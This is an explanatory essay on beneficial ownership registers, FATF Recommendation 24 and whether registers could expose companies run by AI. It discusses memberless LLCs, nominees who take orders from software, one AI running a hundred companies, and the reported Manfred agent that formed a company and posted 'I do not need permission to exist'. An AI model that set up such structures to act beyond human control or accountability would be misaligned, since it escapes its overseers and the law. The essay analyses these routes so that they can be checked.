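# Beneficial ownership registers as a check on companies controlled by AI

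## Companies, their owners on paper and the people behind them

A beneficial ownership register is an official database of the people who ultimately own or control companies. Governments have set up these registers, mostly since 2016, because a company can hold money and sign contracts in its own name while the person behind it stays hidden. They wrote the rules assuming that such a person exists. AI systems that can make business decisions by themselves cast some doubt on that assumption, and it is unclear whether a register would expose a company run by one.

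### What a company is in law

The law treats a company as a person. In *Unmasking Control*, a guide from the International Monetary Fund, Berkhout and Fernando (2022) list the rights that countries generally give to such "legal persons", including the rights to own land and goods and to enter into contracts. A company can also sue and be sued. Its shareholders own it and elect a board of directors, which runs it. The premises, stock and bank balance belong to the company, so a shareholder has no right to simply take its money.

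The debts belong to the company too. Aron Salomon, a boot maker in London, turned his business into a company in 1892 and took 20,001 of its 20,007 shares. When the company failed, its creditors tried to make Salomon pay its debts. In 1896 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that he did not have to. Under this principle, called limited liability, shareholders can lose only what they put in, except in rare cases of wrongdoing.

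Commerce relies on both features, but they also suit anyone who wants to act without being seen. A human being who opens a bank account has to prove their identity, so according to Berkhout and Fernando, the main way to operate anonymously is to own or control a legal person that holds the account. *The Puppet Masters* (van der Does de Willebois, Halter and colleagues, 2011), a World Bank study of hidden ownership, gives an example from Kenya. In 2002 the Kenyan government invited bids for a new passport printing system, and a French firm offered to do the work for €6 million. The government instead signed a €31.89 million contract with Anglo-Leasing and Finance, an unknown British company whose address was a post office box in Liverpool. Anglo-Leasing proposed to subcontract the work to the same French firm. Leaked papers suggested that senior politicians meant to keep the difference. Investigators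 made no progress because they could not find out who controlled Anglo-Leasing.

Anglo-Leasing was a shell company, meaning it had no significant business, staff or assets of its own. Van der Does de Willebois and colleagues reviewed 150 cases of large-scale corruption and found companies hiding the proceeds in 128 of them. More than half of those 128 cases involved a shell. About one scheme in seven used a company that did real business, where dirty money can mix with legitimate income. The review covers only corruption cases that came to light, so it shows how officials hide money but provides little evidence of how many companies exist for that purpose. Many shells are harmless. For example, two firms planning a merger or a joint venture often create one to hold the shares.

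### A shoe shop and its owners

Suppose Nora wants to own a shoe shop without her name appearing anywhere. She pays a formation agent, a business that sets up companies for customers, to create two of them. Brightstep Ltd rents the premises and sells the shoes. Calder Ltd only holds all the shares in Brightstep. Paul takes the shares in Calder and signs a private agreement to vote as Nora tells him and to hand her any dividends. Helen becomes Brightstep's director and signs the lease.

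Calder is the legal owner of Brightstep because the shares are in its name, and Paul is the legal owner of Calder. Nora is the beneficial owner of both companies. A beneficial owner is the natural person (the legal term for a human being) who ultimately owns or controls a company, whoever's name is on its shares. Paul is a nominee, someone who holds shares or a directorship in his own name on another's behalf. Helen may be a real manager who chooses the stock and the staff, but if she signs whatever Nora sends her, she is a nominee too. The formation agent neither owns nor manages the companies, although many agents will supply nominee shareholders and directors for a further fee.

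If Nora had put the Brightstep shares in her own name, anyone looking up the shareholders would have found her. In ACAMS Today's *AI, human accountability and company ownership* (2025), Andres Knobel of the Tax Justice Network, a campaign group, describes a similar shoe business with more and more layers of ownership. He considers the ordinary record of legal ownership sufficient while the seller holds the shares herself, but not once a second company holds them.

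Arrangements like Nora's have been easy to buy. Van der Does de Willebois and colleagues approached formation agents, who charged between US$800 and US$6,000 to set up an anonymous shell and slightly less each year to maintain it. As a test, the project bought a Nevada company with a nominee director in Panama, nominee shareholders and an online account at a major American bank for US$3,695. For identification, the agent and the bank asked only for a scan of a driving licence, and the one supplied showed an old address. The test is about fifteen years old, and the price and the checks may well have changed.

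Companies can also serve as the directors and shareholders of other companies. In the early 1990s Citibank set up a company called Trocca to hold the assets of Raul Salinas, brother of the then president of Mexico. Trocca's board consisted of three Panamanian companies, a Cayman Islands company was listed as a principal shareholder, and Salinas's name was on none of the incorporation papers. These four companies were "shelf companies", which an agent creates and leaves dormant until someone buys them. The Panamanian ones dated from 1979.

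Van der Does de Willebois and colleagues divide nominees into formal nominees, who do the job for a living and have a contract, and front men, who may be relatives or employees with no written agreement. Some kind of stand-in appeared in more than two-thirds of their 150 cases. Some nominees are respectable, such as the brokers who hold shares in listed companies so that trades settle quickly.

The distinction between legal and beneficial ownership is much older than the company. It developed in English trust law, perhaps for crusaders. A landowner leaving for the war needed someone at home with the full powers of an owner, and wanted to be sure of getting the land back. The courts came to treat the man at home as the legal owner and the crusader as the beneficial owner, to whom the land really belonged. Van der Does de Willebois and colleagues conclude from this that beneficial ownership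 is essentially a matter of control, which the owner may exercise indirectly and out of view.

### What a register holds, and who reads it

Nearly every country keeps a company register, and a company officially exists once it is entered there. The register typically shows the company's name, legal form, registered address and directors, and often its shareholders. A search for Brightstep would turn up Helen and Calder, and a search for Calder would turn up Paul. Neither search would turn up Nora, whose name is in an agreement in Paul's desk.

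A beneficial ownership register is supposed to supply the missing name. The British one calls beneficial owners "people with significant control". *Summary guidance for companies* (2025), the government's short guide to it, lists what a company must report about each of them:

- name, date of birth and nationality
- the country where the person usually lives, a home address and a service address
- the date on which the person came to have significant control
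- the ground on which the person qualifies, for example shares, votes or the right to appoint most of the board

The register records shares and votes in bands (over 25% and up to 50%, more than 50% but less than 75%, and 75% or more), so a reader learns only roughly how much Nora holds.

A company officer must identify the people concerned, confirm the details with them and file within 14 days. The company must also file any changes within 14 days, and if nothing has changed for a year, it must confirm that the entry is still correct. A company that cannot obtain the details must file a notice explaining why, since the entry may never be blank. Failing to provide accurate information without a reasonable excuse is a crime, punishable by a fine, up to two years in prison, or both. Until November 2025, companies also had to keep their own register. The law firm RPC's *Guide to people with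 significant control* explains that this duty has ended, but the duty to file with Companies House, the British company registrar, remains.

A reader would probably need two steps to get from Brightstep to Nora. British rules allow a company's entry to name another British company as its controller, provided that the second company has its own entry. Brightstep's entry would then name Calder, and Calder's should name Nora, though it will do so only if whoever files for Calder tells the truth.

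Anyone can look at the British register. Open Ownership helps governments build registers, and its essay *Predictions and facts* lists tax agencies, police, procurement authorities, banks, journalists and civil society groups among the users of such data. A tax agency can look for income that an owner has not declared. A procurement official can check whether two rival bidders for a contract belong to the same person. A journalist who has found a company in a leaked document can look up who owns it.

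Banks ask much the same question before they open an account. A bank is an obliged entity, one of the businesses (lawyers and formation agents are others) that must by law identify their customers and their customers' beneficial owners. It keeps what it learns about Brightstep in a private file, and has files only on its own customers. Unlike a registrar, it sees the money move and can notice payments that make no sense for a shoe shop. At the start, though, it has little to go on except what the customer says. Some bankers use rules of thumb. One compliance officer told van der Does de Willebois and colleagues that more than three layers of companies or trusts between an account and a human being should put a heavy burden of proof on the customer. Their study concludes that an expert criminal with enough money can get round any such check. A register gives the bank something to compare with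 what the customer says, but the comparison is less useful than it looks if the customer also wrote the register entry.

### How registers came about

International rules on hidden ownership came before the registers. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards and grades countries on them, has had such rules since 2003, and the G20 countries agreed their own principles in 2014. Neither the FATF rules nor the G20 principles required countries to build a central database of owners, let alone a public one.

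Britain did build a register. In a notice of 22 March 2016, *Changes that affect you*, Companies House told companies to start recording their people with significant control on 6 April and to begin sending in the details from 30 June. Less than two weeks after the notice, newspapers began to publish the Panama Papers, leaked files from a Panamanian law firm that formed offshore companies for clients around the world. The leak therefore cannot have produced the British register, though people often credit it with starting the registers. According to Berkhout and Fernando, the Panama Papers and the leaks that followed in 2017 and 2021 showed the public how people abuse companies and pushed the subject up the international agenda. In June 2017 Britain extended the duty to eligible Scottish partnerships and some listed companies, according to *Register of people with significant control*, the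 full official guidance.

The European Union introduced rules on beneficial ownership registers through two anti-money-laundering directives, which each member state must write into national law. The fourth directive, of 2015, required every member state to keep the names of companies' beneficial owners in a central register. The fifth, of 2018, opened those registers to the general public, but the EU's Court of Justice reversed this in 2022. National laws came later than the directives. Luxembourg's law on the fourth directive's duties for banks and other professionals is dated 13 February 2018, about three months before the EU adopted the fifth, according to CSSF (2019), a circular from the country's financial regulator. The United States had no federal counterpart until the Corporate Transparency Act became law in 2021.

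### Why the owner has to be human

These laws differ in many ways, including how large a shareholding must be to count, but under all of them a beneficial owner is a natural person. FATF explicitly defines the term this way, and the British guidance uses "an individual" throughout.

If a company could count as a beneficial owner, Brightstep would name Calder and the inquiry would end without making Nora any easier to find. Two companies can even own each other, in which case a search through the shareholders leads back to where it started. Van der Does de Willebois and colleagues call the concept of beneficial ownership "virtually useless" without the rule that the owner must be a human being. Unlike Calder, a human being can also be questioned by the police and sent to prison by a court.

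The same authors support the rule with the factual claim that every legal entity is ultimately controlled by a natural person. They refer to control rather than ownership because some legal persons have no owner. A foundation, for instance, holds assets for a purpose and has no shareholders, but somebody still runs it. In 2011 the claim was hardly controversial. Knobel now thinks that AI may make the concept of beneficial ownership "increasingly obsolete", since software could run a company with no human, or only a very remote one, behind it. Open Ownership is more cautious. It knows of no case in which an AI has owned and controlled a company without human involvement, and it notes that most legal definitions would not let a computer program count as a beneficial owner. But it accepts that an AI may be able to hold effective control of a legitimate company, and that wider use of AI in business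 decisions could change which people a company has to report.

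## What an AI-controlled company is, and why a register might expose it

An AI-controlled company is one in which an AI system, and in practice no human, makes the important decisions that an owner or board would normally keep, such as what the business sells, how much it borrows and where the profits go. Nearly every company has some human who has the formal power to step in. If that person never does, or signs whatever the software produces, the company is still AI-controlled.

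A company is controlled by AI if software runs it, not merely if its director uses AI tools. Suppose Helen, the director of the shoe shop Brightstep, asks an AI model every month which shoes to order. She reads its list, strikes out the sandals because she knows her customers, and places the order. Helen is running the shop. The software would be running it if it ordered the stock, set the prices and paid the suppliers, and Helen had last opened the accounts two years ago. Many real companies will fall between these two cases. For example, a director who approves nineteen suggestions out of twenty may be judging each one, or she may have stopped reading them.

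A company can also run on fixed code without an AI controlling it. A Tax Justice Network article gives the example of a smart contract (a program that carries out agreed terms automatically) that buys gold below one price and sells it above another. The human who chose the two prices made every decision in advance and can still count as the person in control. The article uses "AI" only for systems that act with substantial autonomy, in ways their developers cannot always predict, explain or control, a definition taken from the technology lawyer Lothar Determann.

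### Five test cases

Companies under AI control can look very different in a register. For example, several businesses that sell phone cases online might each have an AI system that chooses the designs, hires the freelancers and moves the money. They might differ only in the humans connected to them.

1. Amir owns all the shares in his company and lets the AI decide everything. He could take back control tomorrow but has never tried.
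2. Rosa is a nominee. For £200 a month she holds the shares and the directorship of a company and does what an AI tells her by email. She may not know that the emails come from software.
3. A memberless company has no human owner. Its founder has left, and nobody has taken the founder's place.
4. The owner on record is "Daniel Marsh". Either he does not exist, or he is a real man whose stolen passport details somebody used.
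5. One AI runs a hundred companies under different names, with a different person on record for each.

These cases can overlap, since each of the hundred companies could have its own Rosa. They can also be hard to tell from ordinary fraud. The Tax Justice Network describes humans who use AI to forge an owner's identity, or to register companies in large numbers, while keeping control themselves. It considers the first much like using a nominee and the second much like stocking shelf companies. From outside, those companies would look like Daniel Marsh's company or the hundred companies, so a reader of the register who spots a false name has found a suspicious company, but not necessarily one controlled by AI.

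### Bayern's company without members

Amir's company is the easy case in law, because it has an owner who has chosen to delegate. It is less obvious that a company can carry on with no human in it at all. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since 2014 that in the United States it can. His method uses the limited liability company (LLC), a form whose owners are called members and whose internal rules come mostly from a private contract, the operating agreement. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets the method out in four steps:

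1. A human founder files the state's paperwork for an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder has the LLC adopt an operating agreement that commits it to act as a particular software system determines.
3. The founder transfers to the LLC the machines that the system runs on and any intellectual property rights over it.
4. The founder withdraws, which leaves the LLC with no members.

The software acts through the company without becoming a legal person itself. When it outputs "accept the offer", the operating agreement treats that output as the company's acceptance. Outside law still applies to the company, so a regulator can restrict it and the state can seek to dissolve it. The company also needs a way to hire a lawyer, because it loses by default if it ignores a lawsuit. Bayern suggests that the founder could put a lawyer on retainer before leaving. The method works with fixed code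 as well as AI, and a simple program that brokers cloud storage would be enough.

The first three steps are fairly ordinary, and the dispute is over the fourth. Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who writes about AI regulation, objected in blog posts and then in a 2019 article that courts would not let an LLC continue after losing its only member. As Bayern reports it, much of the objection rests on definitions. New York's statute defines an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons", so Scherer concludes that a company without members is no longer an LLC. Bayern answers that the definition applies unless the context requires otherwise, and that another section of the same statute sets out when an LLC that has lost its members avoids dissolution.

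Scherer also relies on the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model law that several states have followed. He reads it as requiring either members or managers to run the company. Bayern points out that the act defines a member-managed company as one that is not manager-managed, so a company with neither members nor managers still counts as member-managed. By default, the model act requires a company to dissolve after 90 days without members, though Bayern reads it as letting the operating agreement change that period. Virginia's statute has no default time limit. Even dissolution only begins a winding-up, which may last for years, and the company can still sue and be sued during that time.

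Bayern seems to have the stronger argument about wording, at least as he presents it. He is less convincing when he relies on existing memberless companies. Legislatures allowed LLCs to start without members so they could be used as shelf companies, and Bayern accepts that a dormant company differs from one that trades under software control. A judge could therefore allow a dormant memberless company but not one run by software.

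Scherer's other objection is that the result would be absurd. Bayern replies by asking how the matter would ever reach a judge. He imagines a robot whose LLC buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours discover who owns it and sue. It is unclear what wrong they have suffered, or who should get the house if they win. That is a fair point about neighbours, but a tax authority or a state attorney general would have clearer grounds to sue. Bayern's essay cites no ruling on a company set up this way, so the fourth step remains untested.

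For a register, that dispute may matter less than the alternatives Bayern offers in case he loses it. In one, the founder creates two LLCs, makes each a member of the other and withdraws from both. Each company still has a member, but neither member is human. The Tax Justice Network thinks rings of this kind usually conceal a person who still manages the bank accounts and signs the contracts. If software does those jobs, an investigator will find no such person.

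Another option is to have many human members but leave them powerless. The founder pays 1,000 strangers a small sum to become members, and the operating agreement requires 990 of them to approve any change. Twenty accept a further payment to vote against every change, which makes the software's authority practically permanent. If the members hold equal stakes, each has 0.1%, and the British register records a shareholding only if it is above 25%.

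Bayern adds that a founder could falsely name someone as a member, as with Daniel Marsh's company. Operating agreements are private, so an outsider would have to suspect the arrangement and then prove it.

He has little enthusiasm for the simplest arrangement, in which the founder stays on as sole member. The founder could rewrite the agreement at any time and take the money, so the software's freedom would depend on one person's goodwill. But this arrangement makes the company easier to trace, because there is a real person to name. Delaware's proposed AI company would keep that feature. Fortune (2026) describes an entity managed by an AI agent, with a single member who must keep it adequately funded.

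Bayern's method needs only one state to allow it. American states generally leave a company's internal affairs to the law of the state that chartered it, so a founder can charter the company in the most permissive state and do business elsewhere.

### LoPucki's warning and an older story

Lynn LoPucki, a law professor at UCLA, accepted Bayern's argument and found it alarming. LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, uses that term for legal entities that have no human controllers. The memberless company is the purest example. He makes four claims:

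- Algorithms can lawfully have exclusive control of most types of legal entity in most countries, and not only of American LLCs.
- An entity can quickly move its registration from one jurisdiction to another.
- Governments, especially in the United States, cannot determine who controls the entities they charter, and so cannot tell which have non-human controllers.
- Competition between jurisdictions, together with easy migration, makes it virtually impossible for any one government to regulate algorithmic control.

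American states earn money from charters, the official grants that create companies, so they compete to issue them. A company that can choose its regulator will prefer a lenient one, and LoPucki expects the competition to end in no meaningful regulation. If one state banned algorithmic control, the affected companies could move to a state that allowed it.

His claim about ignorance is the most relevant to registers. He wrote that most American states sell anonymous entities. Under the Ohio Revised Code's *Section 1706.16 Articles of organization* (2021), for example, the founding document of an LLC must give the company's name and the name, street address and signed acceptance of a statutory agent, who receives legal papers for it. The section does not require owners' names. An official reading such a document could not tell Amir's company from a memberless one.

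LoPucki expects algorithmic entities to do best in crime, because they cannot be arrested and do not fear punishment. He mentions another writer's suggestion that one might broker assassinations. His evidence is uneven. The claim about ignorance describes the United States three years before the Corporate Transparency Act, so it needs checking against current law. To show that software could support itself financially, he cited victories at chess, Go and *Jeopardy!* and other people's proposals for vending machines, bike rental and online gambling, but winning games is poor evidence that a program can run a business. The claim about migration is also limited, because moving a company's registration does not by itself move its bank account, and banks have their own duty to identify customers.

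The idea of a company without people is older than the technology needed to run one. *Autonomous Corporate Personhood* (Reyes, 2021) retells a story that the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen published in 1986 about the Personless Corporation, which makes widgets and grows until it sells shares to the public. After its founders retire, it eventually buys back all its shares, dismisses its employees and hands its management to computers. Dan-Cohen argued that its legal position would hardly change, since it could still enforce its contracts and would have to perform them.

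By 2021, according to Reyes, several states had changed their laws to accommodate businesses that run entirely on computer code. Bayern gives the example of Vermont, where blockchain technology may govern an LLC in whole or in part. Reyes argues that the law should treat each artificial system according to its technical and social setting. Under that approach, the law might treat the gold-trading program and an autonomous AI differently, even inside identical companies. If a register entry gave only an owner's details, an official could not tell from it which of the two was inside the company.

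### The Manfred case

In May 2026 an American developer, Justice Conder, claimed to have produced something close to these imagined companies. He runs ClawBank, which offers company formation, bank accounts and digital wallets to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. On 1 May ClawBank announced that an agent called Manfred had set up its own company. Conder said in an emailed statement that Manfred had "autonomously initiated and completed the legal formation of its own corporation", and that to the company's knowledge no AI agent had done this before (quoted in Griffin, 2026, *ClawBank AI Manfred forms its own US corporation and gets bank account*).

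ClawBank also said that Manfred had applied to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, for an employer identification number, and that Manfred held a federally insured bank account and a cryptocurrency wallet. According to Claw Times (2026), the number arrived within seconds through the agency's online portal. The agent's X account posted, "I do not need permission to exist."

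Very little of this has independent confirmation. Griffin and Claw Times both rely on Conder's statements. *AI Agent Files Its Own Company Papers and Opened a Crypto Wallet* (da Costa, 2026) hedges the same claims with "reportedly" and "purportedly". None of the three cites a state filing, names the state or quotes the IRS or the bank. Conder says Manfred formed a corporation, while Claw Times says it formed an LLC. Producing the tax number would not prove that Manfred formed a company, because a state creates a company and the IRS only gives it a number for tax purposes.

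The accounts also conflict on whether a human took part. BlockEden.xyz's *Manfred Has an EIN* (2026) states that no human signed the founding documents. According to Claw Times, such a company is lawful if a human co-signs the initial filing. The blog Rentier Digital first says "no human in the financial loop", then says that "Conder filled a form". These sources are weak, and none supports its version with a document.

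In 2019 the IRS began requiring applicants for an employer identification number, other than government bodies, to name an individual as the "responsible party", meaning the person who controls or manages the entity and its funds. The online form requires that person's own taxpayer number. If the rule still applied in May 2026 and Manfred did obtain a number, the application named a human. Conder is the obvious candidate, although no published document shows this.

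The state filing is harder to reconstruct. If the company was formed in Ohio, where Conder's own firm, Fraction Software LLC, is based, one or more "persons" had to sign the articles and an agent had to sign an acceptance. In company law "person" often includes another company, so the papers may name a firm, although a human would normally have signed for it.

The bank should have identified someone too. The Paypers' *Bank of Bots rolls out financial infrastructure for AI agents* reports on a similar venture that claims to have made the first loan to an AI agent. The agent applied for the loan, signed the agreement with its own cryptographic key and received the money without human involvement at that moment, but its human operator had completed the identity check.

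Claw Times overstates the evidence when it says the company "belongs to the agent itself". Griffin notes that American law still ties ownership to people or registered entities. If Conder or his firm is the owner, Manfred's company resembles Amir's.

It is also uncertain how much Manfred decides. ClawBank later claimed that two of its incorporated agents had negotiated and signed a contract with each other. In Unchained's *ClawBank and Shodai say two AI agents have signed the first Ricardian contract*, Conder says, "I gave them one goal: find another legal entity, and buy or sell something." Conder set the goal, and the agents chose to meet it by trading a logo. If true, ClawBank's claims are evidence that an AI can fill in the forms, but not that a company exists with no human behind it.

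### The argument for registers

Manfred's tax application suggests why registers might help. An AI may do all the work, yet at some point an official form requires the name of a person. The argument that registers could expose AI-controlled companies depends on five premises:

1. The AI needs a legal entity.
2. The law makes that entity name a human.
3. The legal definition picks out a human whose name would reveal the AI's role.
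4. Somebody checks the filing.
5. Someone who is entitled to look at the filing does so, and can act on it.

All five conditions have to hold for the same company. If each held independently for four companies in five, the argument would succeed for about one company in three. Those figures are invented, and the assumption of independence is generous. Anyone trying to hide would look for a place where disclosure and checking are both weak, so the failures would tend to occur together.

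An AI might not need a company. LoPucki argues that entities matter because they give an algorithm an identity it can use to trade with humans while concealing what it is. A company does make it easier to get a lease or an ordinary business account. But LoPucki also describes online businesses that take payment in digital currency and hire people for the offline work. The Bank of Bots loan went to a digital wallet that the agent itself held. An AI could also work inside an existing company whose owners do not know how much it decides, or use a human helper's personal account. A register of companies matters less if an AI can do much of its business in these ways.

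A company may not have to name a human, either because it is exempt or because its founder chose a jurisdiction that requires only an agent's name. A memberless company may have nobody to report even if it tries to comply. How much the register reveals then depends on what the law requires in place of a name. Britain's explanatory notice would at least show a reader that a name was missing.

Even a complete and truthful entry may not mention AI. Amir's entry would correctly give his name, nationality and the size of his shareholding, but the British register has no field for how a company makes its decisions. For the third premise to hold, the name must therefore lead to someone who knows that an AI is in charge, or who cannot explain the business when an investigator asks. Amir would probably meet this condition. Rosa's case is harder. An ordinary nominee's entry is wrong because it should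 name the person she acts for, but Rosa acts for software, which cannot be a beneficial owner. The premise is false if the definition of a beneficial owner identifies nobody, or identifies someone who knows no more than the register records.

Checking matters most for Daniel Marsh's company. Unchecked records are dangerous even when no AI is involved. *How a fraud ring weaponized New Jersey business filings* (Pape, 2026) reports that eight people pleaded guilty in an $11 million scheme. They altered or invented business registry records, then opened accounts in the payee's name at about 30 financial institutions. The fraudsters were human, and the case concerned business records generally, not beneficial ownership entries, but it shows that a false entry can do damage well beyond the registry. The fourth premise is false if the registrar accepts filings without checking them or does the wrong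 kind of check. For example, confirming that an owner exists would expose an invented Daniel Marsh but not Rosa.

Finally, someone has to read the entry. A journalist or a tax inspector usually starts with a reason to look, and a small seller of phone cases may never give them one. In the EU, the general public may have no right to look. Spotting the hundred companies requires a reader who can compare entries in bulk, because each entry may look normal by itself. That reader must then be able to act. LoPucki considers algorithmic entities impossible to punish, but a state can seek to dissolve a company and a bank can close its account. Either step would stop that company from trading, but would not stop the AI if forming another company takes only a fee and a few minutes.

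## The international standard, FATF Recommendation 24

A founder who does not want to name a company's owner can look for a country that does not require this. FATF tries to minimize the number of such countries. Its standard consists of 40 recommendations to governments, and Recommendation 24 covers what a government must be able to find out about companies and other legal persons. Most of the detail is in an Interpretive Note, which countries must also follow.

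The current version of Recommendation 24 dates from 4 March 2022 and took two years of work, according to FATF's *Public Statement on revisions to R.24* (2022). The earlier version let countries choose among several sources of ownership information, including whatever companies and banks already held. CFATF's *FATF adopts amendments to Recommendation 24 and its Interpretive Note* (2022), a notice from FATF's Caribbean counterpart, says the rules changed because criminals had made significant use of companies in several jurisdictions and evaluators had generally found countries poor at stopping them. FATF's *Guidance on Beneficial Ownership of Legal Persons* (2023) helps countries apply the new rules.

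### What a country has to know

FATF defines beneficial owners as the natural persons who ultimately own or control a legal person, including anyone who exercises "ultimate effective control" over it. The word "ultimate" extends the definition to people who act through others, such as Nora. A company may have more than one beneficial owner. Countries may count only shareholders above a set threshold, which cannot exceed 25%. Amir, who owns his whole company and leaves every decision to an AI, is its beneficial owner under this definition even if he has forgotten that the company exists.

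Before it collects any names, a country has to work out which of its legal forms criminals could misuse. FATF (2021) added this duty to its consultation draft, ahead of the older duty to prevent misuse. Under the final Note, the government must describe each type of legal person that its law allows, explain publicly how to create one, assess the risks and act on what it finds. It must also consider the risks from foreign companies. Its authorities need access to ownership information on those that present a risk and have a sufficient link with the country, such as a branch, staff, real estate or a lasting relationship with a local bank. If Bayern's founder charters a company in the most permissive American state and trades in another country, that country cannot leave the company entirely to the American authorities.

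The revised text also requires a "multi-pronged approach", which Regulation Tomorrow's *FATF updates guidance on beneficial ownership of legal persons* (2023) explains as a combination of mechanisms. The company itself must obtain the information, keep it and give it to the authorities on request. A public body, such as a tax office or a dedicated register, must hold it as well. A country may use an alternative to the public body if it also gives the authorities efficient access, but leaving officials to search existing records does not qualify. If these sources are not enough, the country must add others, such as banks' customer files. FATF does not require countries to make the information public.

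The information must also be adequate, accurate and up-to-date, and the Note defines each word:

- Adequate information is enough to identify the beneficial owners and to show by what means they own or control the company.
- Accurate information is information that somebody has verified, using reliable and independent sources to confirm the owner's identity and status. The check can be lighter where the risk is lower.
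- Up-to-date information is as current as possible and reflects any change within a reasonable period. FATF gives one month as an example.

"Status" is the hardest part of the second definition to verify, because a passport cannot show whether Rosa really owns the company in her name. The first definition covers only the means by which natural persons exercise control, so a company could satisfy it without mentioning a decision-maker that is not a natural person. This limits its use for detecting AI, even though an official might expect the entry to explain how decisions reach the company.

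FATF has separate rules for bearer shares and nominees, either of which can defeat a register. A bearer share belongs to whoever physically holds the certificate, so a company that has issued them may not know its own shareholders. Countries must forbid new bearer shares and make holders of old ones either convert them into registered shares or lodge them with a regulated institution or professional. Countries can make nominees disclose their status and their nominator (whoever they act for), license nominees and require them to keep records, or ban the practice.

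### How a recommendation binds

FATF checks countries through mutual evaluations, in which experts from other member countries examine each country's system and publish grades. It cannot fine a government or strike down a law. The Legal 500's *A Passing Grade With Homework* (2026) explains the two sets of grades. For technical compliance, the evaluators compare the country's laws and powers with each recommendation and rate them compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant. For effectiveness, they rate how well the country achieves 11 "Immediate Outcomes" in practice, as high, substantial, moderate or low. Recommendation 24 is graded for technical compliance. Its counterpart for effectiveness is Immediate Outcome 5, which covers whether the country keeps criminals from misusing companies and whether the authorities can get ownership information.

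Countries comply with FATF's standards much better in law than in practice. In FATF's 2022 review of its previous round of evaluations, as reported by CoinGeek, 76% of countries were technically compliant across all subjects, but effectiveness was 21%. The figures for company ownership were lower, with about half of countries having satisfactory laws and about one in ten having satisfactory results.

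Those grades mostly measured countries against the old text. FATF's first two reports of the new round appeared in December 2025 (FATF, 2026). Its plenaries then adopted seven more by the end of October 2026, on Austria, Italy, Singapore, Canada, Türkiye, Mexico and the United States. Nine reports are too few to say how countries worldwide are doing under the revised standard. Canada is a reasonable example of a middling result. It was graded partially compliant on Recommendation 24 and was not rated "low" for effectiveness on any outcome.

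A country with poor results goes into enhanced follow-up, the more intensive of FATF's two reporting tracks. In the new round, countries also receive a roadmap of "Key Recommended Actions" with a deadline, as FATF (2026) explained after its June plenary. FATF may put countries with strategic deficiencies on its grey list, formally called "jurisdictions under increased monitoring". Business Standard's *FATF adds Kuwait, Papua New Guinea to increased monitoring list* (2026) lists 22 countries as of February. Two countries joined and two left in June, according to U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026), and four more left in October, so 18 remain. One of them is the British Virgin Islands, where agents have formed many offshore companies.

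The grey list works mainly through banks. The National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026) says that American banks should consider the list when they assess risk, but that their legal duties come from American law. FATF does not ask banks to apply stricter checks to every customer connected with a listed country. A government may still want to get off the list if its companies find it harder to open accounts abroad. This pressure is indirect, and it probably affects a country less if the rest of the world needs its banks.

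### The United States in 2026

The United States is such a country. FATF (2026) visited in March 2026 and published its assessment on 1 December. Charles Pycraft, who writes about offshore finance, reports in *FATF US evaluation 2026* that FATF rated the country partially compliant on Recommendation 24 and low on Immediate Outcome 5. According to Pycraft (2026), the evaluators found that American rules leave out domestic companies and American owners, and that nobody checks the information the remaining companies submit. FATF estimated that the rules now reach 11,667 foreign companies a year, whereas the original plan was to cover 32 million companies. State registries generally do not ask for beneficial owners either. People filed more than five million applications to form American companies in 2025, according to the Turkish news report *FATF, ABD'yi artırılmış izlemeye aldı; kurumsal şeffaflıkta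 eksiklikler sürüyor*.

The United States also received a low grade for effectiveness on ownership in 2016. FATF's *United States' progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering* (2024) records that its technical grade rose from non-compliant to largely compliant in March 2024. Companies had begun reporting their owners to the federal government that January. Most of them no longer have to, and the technical grade has fallen again.

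Overall, the United States scored high or substantial on nine of the 11 outcomes, and ABC Color's *El GAFI alerta de deficiencias contra el blanqueo en Estados Unidos* (2026) reports 6,441 convictions for money laundering between 2021 and 2025. American investigators can evidently achieve a lot without a general register. Pycraft notes that they can identify owners in complex investigations, but that scattered information and slow access prevent them from looking for suspicious companies systematically. This system would therefore be unlikely to expose an AI-controlled company that never attracts an investigation.

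FATF placed the United States in enhanced follow-up, with three years to complete its roadmap. This is not the grey list, although the Turkish report's headline uses a phrase that translates as "increased monitoring", FATF's term for the grey list. The roadmap includes ending the exemption for American owners. In August, five months after the evaluators' visit, the government had made that exemption permanent, as Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026) explains. So far the prospect of a poor rating has not changed American policy.

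### What FATF has published on AI

FATF's main work on the subject is its *Horizon Scan AI and Deepfakes*, a study of present and future risks from AI in money laundering, terrorist financing and the financing of weapons proliferation. When FATF (2025) announced the scan in October 2025, it warned that criminals could exploit generative AI and AI agents. For example, fraudsters can produce deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) in bulk. According to *5 Key Takeaways from the FATF Horizon Scan Report on Deepfakes*, a blog post by Shufti Pro, a company that sells identity checks, the scan came out on 22 December and also covers the use of AI to make compliance work and law enforcement more efficient.

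The newsletter The Riffle lists "autonomous AI agents executing laundering operations without human intervention" among the scan's future risks, which comes closer to the case of an AI-controlled company. But this risk concerns who carries out the crime, not who controls a company. An agent could launder money through a company that a human owns and runs, and an AI-controlled company might break no law. FATF's announcement does not address who the beneficial owner would be if such an agent also ran the company.

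FATF's statements in 2026 have mostly been about fraud. CMS's *FATF warnings on risks of cyber enabled fraud*, a law firm's summary of a FATF paper, describes AI and deepfakes as tools fraudsters use to enhance their abilities. The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List* reports that FATF's president, Giles Thomson, warned in October that AI was making impersonation more convincing. This work is relevant to Daniel Marsh's company because a deepfake might get an invented owner through an identity check. It offers little help with a company that has a real person on record but no human in charge.

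### Rosa's missing nominator

Suppose Rosa is paid to follow an AI's emailed instructions. FATF's glossary defines a nominee as an individual or legal person who acts for another individual or legal person, the nominator, on the nominator's direct or indirect instructions. How these definitions apply to software is a matter of interpretation, and the readings below are not FATF's own.

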